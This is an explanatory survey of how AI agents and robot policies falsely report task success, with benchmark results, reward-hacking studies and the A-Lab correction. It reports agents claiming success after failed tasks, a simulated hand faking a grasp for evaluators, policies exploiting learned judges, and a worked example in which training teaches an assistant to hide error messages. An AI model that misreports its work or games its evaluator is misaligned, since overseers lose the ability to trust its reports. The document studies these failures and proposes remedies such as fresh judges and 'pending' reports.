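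The share of failures that an agent reports as successes can also rise while the share of its success claims that are false falls. In a smaller comparison, Bai and colleagues had Claude Code command the arm either one action at a time or through programs, with 90 episodes each. Acting one step at a time, it failed 38 times and claimed success after 27 of those failures (71%). With programs, it failed 22 times and claimed success after 19 of those failures (86%). But the share of its success claims that were false was lower with programs, at about 22% compared with 34%, assuming that it claimed success every time it succeeded.

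An agent's claims of success, like a detector's "success" verdicts, become less reliable when the robot fails more often. On a real robot arm, Claude Code succeeded in only 39.4% of episodes. Bai and colleagues don't report how often it claimed success in those episodes. If it again claimed success after every success and after 82% of its failures, about 56% of its claims would have been false.

### Why other tests give lower rates

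Two other tests of recent models found fewer claims of success after failures. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents unusual rules to follow, such as a particular order for stacking objects. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs for 25 simulated manipulation tasks without a depth camera.

| Test | Model | Failures that ended in a claim |
|---|---|---|
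| RUIBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% |
| RUIBench | GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% |
| ICLWorld, robot tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% |
| ICLWorld, robot tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 24% |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, in two harnesses | 34.2% and 26.8% |
| CodeActionBench | GPT-6 Astra | 15.0% |

The last figure represents only three of 20 failures, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of its 75 attempts. Even so, the gap between 15% and 71% for the same model is too large to be chance. One likely reason is that an agent cannot claim success if it exhausts its budget halfway through a task. A tight budget or a very long task can therefore lower the rate without making the agent any better at recognizing failure, so none of these numbers should be quoted as the rate for a model.

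Whether a claim counts as false also depends on the scoring program. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a review of every failed trial in a study of robot agents. The review attributed fewer than half of the failures to the agent. In some trials, the program required a numerical threshold that the instruction did not mention. In others, the instruction was ambiguous, and the program tested for a different meaning from the one the agent acted on. An agent may reasonably report success in such cases. The review found one clear false report, in which the agent had to lower two slices of bread into a toaster and reported success although the bread had not gone down.

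RUIBench may also contain some cases of this kind. It counts an episode as a failure if a physics check flags a problem, such as an object jumping more than 3 centimeters without contact, and an agent could hardly be expected to report that.

### Agents that claim too much and agents that never report

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced VIGIL, a test that scores the state of the world and the final report separately. They ran 20 models through the same 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. At each step, the model receives one picture from the robot's viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by choosing a point in the picture, or end the episode with a report. The model can tell whether an action worked only by looking at the next picture.

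The report contains a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off", and a program compares this with the simulator's state. The first score, $W$, is 1 if the world meets the goal at the end of the episode. The second also requires a correct report:

$$B = W \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{the agent ended with a report that matches the world}]$$

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B lost most of its points because it failed to report that it had finished. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal, it kept going, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps.

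| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | False reports, share of all episodes | No report, share of episodes where goal was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 4.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | about 10% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 6.0% |

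A stricter standard for claiming success might help some agents but not others. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, made false reports in 69.9% of all episodes, so a stricter standard might improve it. The same change would probably make InternVL3.5-38B worse, because that model already fails to report half of its successes.

An agent that fails a task scores zero on $B$ whether it admits the failure or claims success. Chen, Fang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if it had ended every episode by reporting "success". InternVL3.5-38B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have fallen from 56.4% to 45.8%, but only because one task in eight asks for a label such as "open" or "off", for which "success" is always wrong. On the other tasks, always claiming success can never lower $B$. Ranking agents by $B$ alone would therefore reward claiming success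 regardless of the outcome, which the test was meant to expose, so $B$ needs to be read alongside the false-report rate.

In the label tasks, the robot starts with an appliance in view and only has to report the appliance's state. GPT-5.4 ended 92.8% of these episodes with the appliance properly visible, but gave the right label in only 72.0%. In one episode, Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported that a closed microwave was open. A wrong report doesn't always mean that the model misjudged the appliance's state. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on these tasks because it only answered "success" or "fail".

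### Robot policies that trust their joints over the camera

The movement policies that carry out a planner's steps can continue as if a failed step had worked, even though they don't write reports. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this false completion. The paper studies π0, a vision-language-action model that receives the robot's joint and gripper positions along with the instruction and camera images.

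In the first experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere. The researchers made the gripper close too early, next to the cup. The body readings then looked like those of a successful grasp, while the camera showed an empty gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm continued to the destination without the cup. When the researchers replaced the body readings with zeros, the arm did this in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

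A closed gripper shows that the robot carried out the closing motion, but the policy apparently relied on it as evidence that the action had achieved its intended outcome. Removing the readings is a poor solution, because success in normal use fell from 70% to 40% without them.

ReViP keeps the body readings and strengthens the visual evidence. A separate vision-language model looks at the scene and works out what stage the task has reached, for example that the cream cheese is no longer in the gripper. Instead of passing this on as text, the system uses the model's internal representation to adjust the features that the policy has extracted from the images and the instruction:

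$$\tilde{P} = P + \alpha(\gamma \odot P + \beta)$$

$P$ stands for the original features and $\tilde{P}$ for the adjusted ones. The observing model produces $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\odot$ means that each feature has its own multiplier. The system learns the overall strength $\alpha$ in training.

Li, Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks with deliberate disruptions. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after it has held an object for a while. In two, the target swaps places with a similar object, and in one, the target and its destination both move. π0 completed 36% of the runs. ReViP completed 59%, or 62% with a larger observing model. On a real arm, π0 recovered from a dropped object and finished the task in 7 of 20 runs, compared with 15 of 20 for ReViP. The observing model adds about 18 milliseconds to each decision.

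These scores count completed tasks, so they don't directly show how many false completions the method prevented. π0 also has no way to declare that it has finished, so the researchers treat it as declaring completion when the robot's actions stop changing much. A stuck robot could also meet that definition.

### What might explain the claims

Some false claims may come from missing evidence. In six of the RUIBench tasks, the last camera images hardly show the outcome, such as whether the robot played the right tune on a xylophone. In a seventh, folding a T-shirt, an error of 2 centimeters covers only about eight pixels. Bai and colleagues left these seven tasks out when they examined whether failures were visible. Judging from their percentages, about half of Claude Code's false claims (49 of 96) and two fifths of Codex's (31 of 78) came from these tasks. Nobody has tested how many of these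 claims the agents would have withdrawn with better sensors.

An agent can also misread the evidence it has. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models had to steer a real four-legged robot to within a meter of a table. They often stopped short, and some older models claimed the robot was getting nearer while it was moving away.

Other false claims seem to involve **evidence that the agent had but did not use**. For the remaining 23 tasks in RUIBench, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the instruction, a hint, and the last images that the agent had received before its claim. With no memory of the episode, this judge recognized 33 of Claude Code's 47 false claims (70.2%) and 38 of Codex's 47 (80.9%). It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's, so it wasn't just rejecting every claim.

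This result is most informative for Codex, because the agent and the judge were the same model. GPT-6 Astra could evidently recognize most of these failures, yet as the agent it had claimed success with the same images available. For Claude Code, the judge may have been better at reading the images than Claude Opus 5.5. Even for Codex, the judge didn't have the long history of the episode, and it had only one question to answer, whereas the agent also had to choose what to do next. The experiment can't show which of these differences explains the judge's better performance.

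Bai and colleagues also checked whether the agents had asked for another view before claiming success. In 69.7% of cases for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex, they had not. These percentages apparently refer only to the false claims that the judge caught (23 of 33 and 35 of 38), not to all false claims. The agents still had visual feedback, because the software sent them new images after every reply that moved an arm.

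There is good experimental evidence that π0 relies on body sensing, because Li, Li and colleagues changed its body readings and saw its behavior change. It is less clear whether agents like Claude Code and Codex do too. They also receive readings of the robot's joints and gripper, but Bai and colleagues did not test the agents without them.

Finally, the agents may report success **out of habit** to end an episode. For ten models in VIGIL, 65% to 88% of false "success" reports came when the robot had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Chen, Fang and colleagues point out that the model may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a standard way to end the episode, and that their test can't distinguish between the two.

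Codex declared two RUIBench tasks complete even though it reported fallen pieces in its closing messages. In one task, it said that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that a blue one had fallen over. In the other, it had replaced a chess king with a knight and said that the knight was lying on its side. This fits a habit of declaring tasks complete, but Codex may also have failed to realize that the fallen pieces mattered.

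None of these results is evidence that the agents intended to deceive anyone. The studies compare reports with the state of the world, which doesn't establish whether a model had concluded that the task had failed and then reported something else. In the two examples above, Codex volunteered the facts that contradicted its claim.

### Checking each action

An obvious remedy is to check every grasp and placement and tell the agent when one has failed. Bai and colleagues tried this with Claude Code in 60 episodes, and in another 60 the software also retried failed actions automatically. The counts below follow from their percentages:

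| | Failed episodes | False claims | Failures that ended in a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 of 60 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Agent told of failed actions | 16 of 60 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Failed actions also retried | 20 of 60 | 15 | 75.0% |

The number of false claims hardly changed, even though the share in the last column fell steadily. With automatic retries, the share fell because the agent failed more often (task success went from 73.3% to 66.7%), and there was one more false claim than with no check. With so few episodes, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no reason to think the checks helped much.

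The checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements, but only 2 of 32 corrective retries recovered a failed grasp. A more basic problem is that a robot can place every domino exactly as planned but still leave them too far apart for one to topple the next.

Chen, Fang and colleagues tried something similar in VIGIL by telling models when an object was out of reach or an obstacle had blocked their path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of goals reached rose by 13.9 points, and its share both reached and correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its share of goals both reached and correctly reported rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting at all. Information about individual actions seems to help mainly those models whose reports already follow what they see.

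Written warnings don't seem to do much either. VIGIL's standard instructions tell the model not to report success just because it looks plausible. When Chen, Fang and colleagues removed these warnings for 20 openly available model configurations, $B$ changed by at most 4.8 points, and models that rarely reported still rarely reported. The comparison did not include closed models such as Gemini.

### A last look and a fresh judge

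The software could reject "done" until the agent has taken new images after its last action. This would have affected nearly all of Codex's false claims that the judge caught. But looking again may not be enough. The agents already had images that showed the failure, and Claude Code had looked again before making 10 of the 33 false claims that the judge caught. It would probably help more to have the agent state what in the images supports each item of the success criterion. For the dominoes, the agent would have to check that every piece is upright and close enough to the next. Bai and colleagues did not test either change.

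There is better evidence for a fresh judge, although only from images that the researchers examined afterwards. Suppose that the judge had reviewed all of Claude Code's claims in the table of 1,000 episodes, and had done as well as it did on the 23 tasks:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 668 | 32 | 700 |
| False claims | 73 | 173 | 246 |
| Total | 741 | 205 | 946 |

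About 10% of the accepted claims would be false, compared with 26% before. This estimate is optimistic, because the judge would do worse on the seven tasks whose outcomes are hardly visible in the images. On six of those tasks, it rejected many true completions.

After the judge rejects a claim of success, the agent still has to fix the failure. If a domino has fallen, for example, the agent has to stand it up again without knocking over the others. Bai and colleagues didn't return the judge's verdicts to the agents, so their study doesn't show whether doing so would have raised task success. Even if the agent can't fix the failure, the verdict lets the overseer know that the task isn't done.

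*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false success among software agents and found that model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete. In one of its two test environments, long and complicated sequences of actions also swayed the judges. A judge of a robot's work should therefore decide from the images and the success criterion before it reads the agent's account. The account may still contain useful information, such as Codex's remark about the fallen domino, so the judge could read it afterwards and reject the claim of success if the agent's own description contradicts it.

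### When "done" is the wrong question

The outcomes in all of these tests were available within minutes. The time limits in RUIBench run from 4 to 30 minutes, and a scripted robot takes 38 seconds on average to complete a task. VIGIL episodes end after at most 40 steps. Even the longer trials in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* did not involve slow effects. The median trial took 18 minutes on one benchmark and 33 on another, but the robot moved for less than a minute of that time. The claims below about outcomes that take hours or days are therefore inferences.

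A fresh judge would lose much of its advantage when an effect is slow. It caught false claims because the last images showed that something had gone wrong, and there are no such images in the first minutes of a wash. The judge can still reject a claim that the plates are clean, but it cannot predict which washes will fail.

In such cases, the agent needs to be able to report "pending". The two tests that examine reports most closely, RUIBench and VIGIL, don't offer this option. In RUIBench, the agent can only declare the task complete or give up, and none of VIGIL's eight statuses covers an outcome that is still pending.

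A "pending" status could easily let an agent avoid ever reporting an outcome. An agent that always answered "pending" would make no false success claims, but it would be as unhelpful as a model that wanders around the house until its steps run out. A "pending" report should therefore give the next check and the deadline from the agent's record. A test of such reports would have to count two more kinds of error: calling an outcome pending when the agent could already judge it, and leaving it pending after the planned check.

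Software can also use the earliest time in the success criterion to reject premature reports of success. If a wash takes 120 minutes, the software can reject any report of clean plates until 120 minutes after the wash starts, without a judge or a camera.

After 120 minutes, checking the clock no longer helps identify unsupported reports. A robot that reports clean plates without opening the door will usually be right, because most washes work. A test that only compares reports with the state of the world, as VIGIL and RUIBench do, would give it credit. With slow, reliable machines, an agent could build an excellent record this way and still miss every failure. A test for delayed outcomes should therefore also check whether the agent looked at the plates before reporting on them.

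## Training agents on judgments made before the outcome is known

A success judgment can also shape what a robot learns. In reinforcement learning, training works roughly like this:

1. The robot attempts a task.
2. A person or a model scores what is visible at that moment.
3. The training software treats the score as a reward and adjusts the robot's policy so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent.
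4. The robot tries again, often thousands of times.

The robot therefore learns to produce whatever looks successful when the judge scores it. Suppose the judge scores a dishwasher run as soon as the machine starts. A robot that packs the plates too tightly for water to reach them gets the same score as one that loads them properly. If tight packing is faster and training also rewards speed, the robot will learn to pack tightly.

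In the best-known example, from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human preferences. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains, a person compared pairs of short video clips, software fitted a reward function to those choices, and the agent learned from that reward. In a grasping task, the agent learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the evaluators had a single view of the scene. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

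### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this problem mathematically. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $o(s)$ the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what happened, which gives the sequence an apparent value of

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

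Training maximizes the average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is not truly the best, it has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates its results more than before. In "overjustification", the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the true result is worse because the agent spent effort making its work visible. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

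In one example, an AI assistant installs a driver and can then try to install a second program, an attempt that succeeds half the time. The evaluator reads only the log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. The outcome is worth 11 if both installations work, −4 if the second fails and the log shows the error, −5 if the second fails and the assistant hides the error, and 1 if the assistant stops after the driver. Suppose that when the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator considers a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely. The evaluator then values such a log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

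| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 | (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 |

Training would teach this assistant to hide errors. With these values, honest logging would score better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a failure had occurred when the log recorded none.

If the evaluator is too suspicious, the agent does too much to prove that its actions worked. In a companion example, the assistant produces a long log to prove that an installation worked, which the evaluator would rather not read. A robot might similarly keep opening an oven to show that the food is cooking, which lets the heat out.

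An agent doesn't need to hide bad work if the effects are slow to appear. One minute into a wash, well-loaded and badly loaded dishwashers look the same from outside, so they have the same $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and the reward gives the robot no reason to load the machine well. This example is an inference from the theory, which Lang and colleagues tested only on small software examples. When they corrected for the evaluator's limited view, they got the best policy in three of four cases, one of them by luck, but the correction required knowing exactly what the evaluator would believe.

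### What learned judges teach robots

Few developers can afford to have people score thousands of attempts, so many use vision-language models as judges. These models make mistakes even on ordinary recordings, and a policy trained on their scores can learn to exploit those mistakes.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, with a judge model's estimates of progress as the only reward. The policies reached 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini. In most of the failures, the judge gave high scores although the robot had not done the task. With the paper's own judge, which had learned from videos that included mistakes, policies reached 50% success on 24 tasks. Policies exploited this judge much more often when it was trained only on expert videos. Newer general-purpose models may be harder to exploit than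 GPT-5.

Some judges report success too early. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the judge often reported success before the robot had fitted a nut in place. The robot collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task. To fix this, the researchers cut off a few successful demonstrations at every step to make clips labeled as finished or unfinished. A second model then rewrites the judge's instructions, and the software keeps each new version that scores better on the clips. Rejecting unfinished attempts counts 100 times as much toward the score as recognizing successes. A developer could perhaps use similar clips to keep a judge from counting plates as clean just because the dishwasher is running.

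A developer who measures true success would notice that such a robot never finishes its task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a problem that is easier to miss. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned judge called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points. The pattern was similar when they ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

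| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Before training, Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most achieved little. If training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the overall average, as it was for both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Robometer also looked accurate overall, because most failures were easy to recognize.

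The same calculation suggests what would happen with failures that appear late. In the simplified model that Luo and colleagues use, training changes the probability of an outcome with score $r$ from $p_0$ to

$$p \propto p_0\, e^{r/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. The following numbers are invented, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a judge that scores the dishwasher when it starts:

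| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine doesn't start | 0.1 | 60% | 23% |
| It starts, and the dishes come out clean | 0.9 | 25% | 48% |
| It starts, and the dishes come out dirty | 0.9 | 15% | 29% |

The success rate nearly doubles, but so does the rate of dirty dishes. Both before and after training, 37.5% of the washes that start leave the dishes dirty.

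Luo and colleagues suggest a check before training. The developer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and looks at whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Predictions from this check were right in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. For slow effects, somebody would have to wait for the true outcomes of these few hundred runs, but a full training run took 5,040 attempts.

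To correct the scores, they used the simulator to put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then had Robometer score the new pictures. The wrong drawer then appeared in its starting position, so opening it earned little credit. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. This method can't correct for dirty dishes inside a closed machine, because the pictures would look the same whether the dishes were clean or dirty.

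A judge can also become less reliable as the robot improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), some failed attempts left an object hovering over a tray. Training the robot reduced the number of these failures that the judge accepted, but the judge accepted a larger share of those that still occurred. In those, the object tended to be below the tray's rim, where the camera gave weaker evidence.

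### Is a pending outcome a success or a failure?

If a judge can only label an action "success" or "failure", the developer has to decide how to score one whose outcome is pending. Counting it as a success risks a false positive, and counting it as a failure risks a false negative. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared the effects of these two errors by flipping rewards at random. Performance fell sharply as false positives increased, but much less as false negatives did.

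That favors withholding the reward, but systematic false negatives can also distort learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied language models whose judge rejected every correct answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese. The paper also notes that a model can't learn from a subject in which the judge rejects every answer. A robot that gets credit only for quick results might similarly learn to microwave food that it should have put in the oven. It would be better to leave attempts out of the training data until somebody knows how they turned out.

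False labels can also reinforce themselves if a judge learns from its own verdicts. *EvoHIL* (2026) prevents this by requiring a person to confirm a success before the judge can learn from it as a positive example. For a slow effect, the person would have to wait until the effect has occurred, because someone who has only seen the dishwasher start can't tell any better than the judge whether the plates will come out clean.

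When robots learn by imitation, a failure falsely labeled a success becomes an example to copy. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested whether software could find such examples among simulated attempts that a robot had labeled as successes. In a peg-insertion task, the software found 65% of the false successes from data on joint movements and 94% from a camera image of the final state. Bedi did not measure how much the false examples harm a policy that learns from them.

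### Showing the evaluator a simulated future

A developer can show evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a score, rather than asking them to guess how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight simulation in *RLHS*. They tested it with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which products have it. The customer then buys something or leaves. In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the chatbot at this point. With hindsight simulation, the evaluator learns whether the product had the feature before rating the chatbot. A larger language model plays the customer and the evaluator and simulates the outcome.

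The researchers scored the true result as −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. In one experiment, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71, even though its ratings were almost perfect. The chatbot trained with hindsight averaged 0.18.

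Liang, Hu and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer looking only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

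The simulator didn't have to be very good. When the researchers replaced the simulator's large model with the small one they were training, the true result fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They explain that the simulator's errors didn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot couldn't gain by making false claims.

This protection probably wouldn't carry over fully to robots. A robot's simulator has to predict the physical results of the robot's own actions, so the robot may learn to choose actions that the simulator gets wrong. There seems to be no published test of hindsight simulation with robots, but researchers train robots inside learned simulators, where this problem already occurs. *WoVR* (2026) shows a simulator predicting a successful grasp that fails on the real robot. *VLAW* (2026) attributes such overoptimistic predictions to training data that consist mostly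 of successes, and adds real attempts, including failures, to the data. In *WorldLine* (2026), a vision-language model judged simulated videos of robot attempts, and even with the best simulator it predicted success or failure correctly only 74% of the time. A simulator may well do worse when it has to predict the effects of a slow leak over a week.

### Choosing a reward for a late outcome

A developer who wants to train a robot on slow effects has four main options:

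| What earns the reward | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Waiting for every result | Too few results to learn from |
| An early measurement that predicts the outcome | Collecting enough past outcomes to find a good predictor | The robot improves the measurement but not the outcome |
| A simulated outcome | Building and testing the simulator | The robot exploits the simulator's errors |
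| A sound checking procedure | Time and equipment for the checks | The robot checks too much, or only for show |

Waiting for the outcome is the safest option if the robot can collect enough results. At two hours per wash, the 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs would take 420 days with one dishwasher or about four days with a hundred. If each result took a week, even a hundred machines would need almost a year. Waiting also doesn't reveal hidden effects unless somebody looks for them.

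Early measurements are common in medicine, and *Impatient Bandits* (2025) gives the example of using changes in cholesterol to predict heart disease a year later. For robots, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) defines the reward at each moment as the probability of eventual success, given everything observed so far. A model learns these probabilities from the final results of earlier attempts. However, the relation between early signs and final results can change as the robot learns. For example, hot water in a dishwasher may predict clean plates at first. A robot rewarded for hot water might then start choosing the hottest program and ignoring a blocked spray arm, which would make hot water a worse predictor. The developer therefore has to keep collecting true outcomes and updating the model during training.

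Simulating an outcome makes most sense for well-understood processes, such as water heating in a kettle. It is a poor choice for failures that nobody has thought to include in the simulator.

The developer could also reward the robot for checking its work properly, by recording the starting state, inspecting the result at the planned time, and reporting what it finds. If reporting a failure earns as much as reporting a success, the robot has no reason to hide a failure. None of the studies above tested this, but overjustification suggests that a robot rewarded for every check might check too often, for example by opening the oven once a minute. The developer could reward only the checks in the original plan, and only if they use evidence that could reveal a failure. The robot would still need a separate reward for clean plates, because it could earn the full reward for checking even if every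 wash failed.

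## How human overseers can check results that arrive later

In November 2023, the scientists behind the A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. More than two years later, in January 2026, they reduced the count to 36 and explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software.

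*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that make compounds in powder form. Nobody can tell by looking whether a powder is the right compound, so the laboratory tests each one. The robots mix the ingredients, bake them for hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray instrument, which records a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network identifies the compounds from this pattern, and a second program checks the answer by calculating the expected pattern and fitting it to the measurement. If the target compound makes up less than half of the product, the laboratory tries another recipe.

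### The dispute over the A-Lab's count

Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave pointed out serious problems with the analysis. He and others then went through the results compound by compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and many compounds had more than one:

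| Problem | Compounds affected | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement very poorly | 18 | Wrong reading |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 | Criterion changed after the result |
| Nothing showed that the product was the predicted ordered form and not a known disordered one | 24 | Criterion too loose |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 | Wrong test of "new" |

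The last column is an interpretation of their findings. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered structures, so a disordered compound that chemists had known for decades could appear there as an unknown ordered compound.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data supporting the results and agreed that a person could analyze the patterns better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

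The *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published in January 2026, removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. This reduced the successes from 41 to 40 and the targets from 58 to 57. The team then reanalyzed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, or 63% of the 57 targets. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could also explain the patterns.

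The critics counted errors in a different set of 36 compounds, which included two that had needed human help and left out seven that made up less than half of the product.

The critics were largely right about novelty, and the correction no longer makes the broader claim. The two sides still disagree about identification. The A-Lab team checked its own work, although independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as a success.

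### Wrong readings and wrong criteria

KMn₃O₆ is an example of misread data. Leeman and colleagues point out that the calculated pattern missed some of the main peaks, and that a known compound with slightly less potassium would explain those peaks better. An overseer can deal with this kind of error by having someone reread the same data more carefully.

With Mg₃NiO₄, by contrast, both sides agree that the diffraction pattern lacks the extra peaks that would have appeared if the magnesium and nickel atoms had been ordered as predicted. The A-Lab team counted the product as a success because its criterion accepted disordered versions, while the critics consider it an ordinary mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. Somebody has to decide what the laboratory was supposed to make, because rereading the pattern won't settle the disagreement.

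For a few compounds, neither remedy is enough. Tin and antimony are hard to distinguish with X-rays because they have nearly the same number of electrons. The predicted ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony therefore has almost the same X-ray pattern as a known disordered one. Telling the two compounds apart would take a different kind of measurement.

An overseer can look for all of these problems by asking whether a less interesting explanation would fit the evidence equally well. Some of the A-Lab scientists have since built a program that does this, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). It searches through combinations of known compounds and reports every combination that fits the pattern well. If several do, it leaves the choice to an expert or another instrument. This takes more computing than stopping at the first good fit, and experts have to spend time on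 the ambiguous cases.

A correction also has to reach the people who used the first result. *AEGIS* (July 2026), a paper on laboratory robots, still gives the A-Lab's result as 41 of 58, six months after the correction. A laboratory that keeps a list of who received each result can at least tell them when it changes.

### What the agent should hand over

A useful report from an agent to its overseer gives each intended outcome one of three statuses. "Done" means that evidence shows the success criterion was met, "failed" means that evidence shows it was not met or can no longer be met, and "pending" covers everything else. The report should also give the evidence, when the agent collected it, what the agent didn't check, and who will make the next check.

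Suppose a home robot starts the dishwasher at 7:00 on Monday evening and reports five minutes later:

| Outcome | Status | Evidence | Not checked | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dishes from the sink are in the machine | Failed | Photo of a pan that didn't fit, 6:56 pm | Other rooms | None; the owner washes the pan |
| The wash has started | Done | Display shows 1:57 left and the pump is audible, 7:03 pm | Water temperature | None |
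| Every plate is clean by 9:30 pm | Pending | Photos of the dirty plates, 6:50 pm | Whether the spray arms turn | 9:25 pm, robot |
| The floor under the cabinet stays dry for a week | Pending | Photo of the dry floor, 6:48 pm | The hose connection at the back | 9:25 pm and Tuesday 8 am, robot; next Monday 7 pm, owner |

An owner can read this in half a minute. A report of just "done" would have left out three of the four rows. The times matter because a photograph from 6:48 can't show that the floor is dry at 9:25. The column of unchecked items shows the owner where to look if something seems wrong.

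An entry for the A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds should say "pending" only if the team planned to test them with another instrument. Otherwise, it should say "unresolved".

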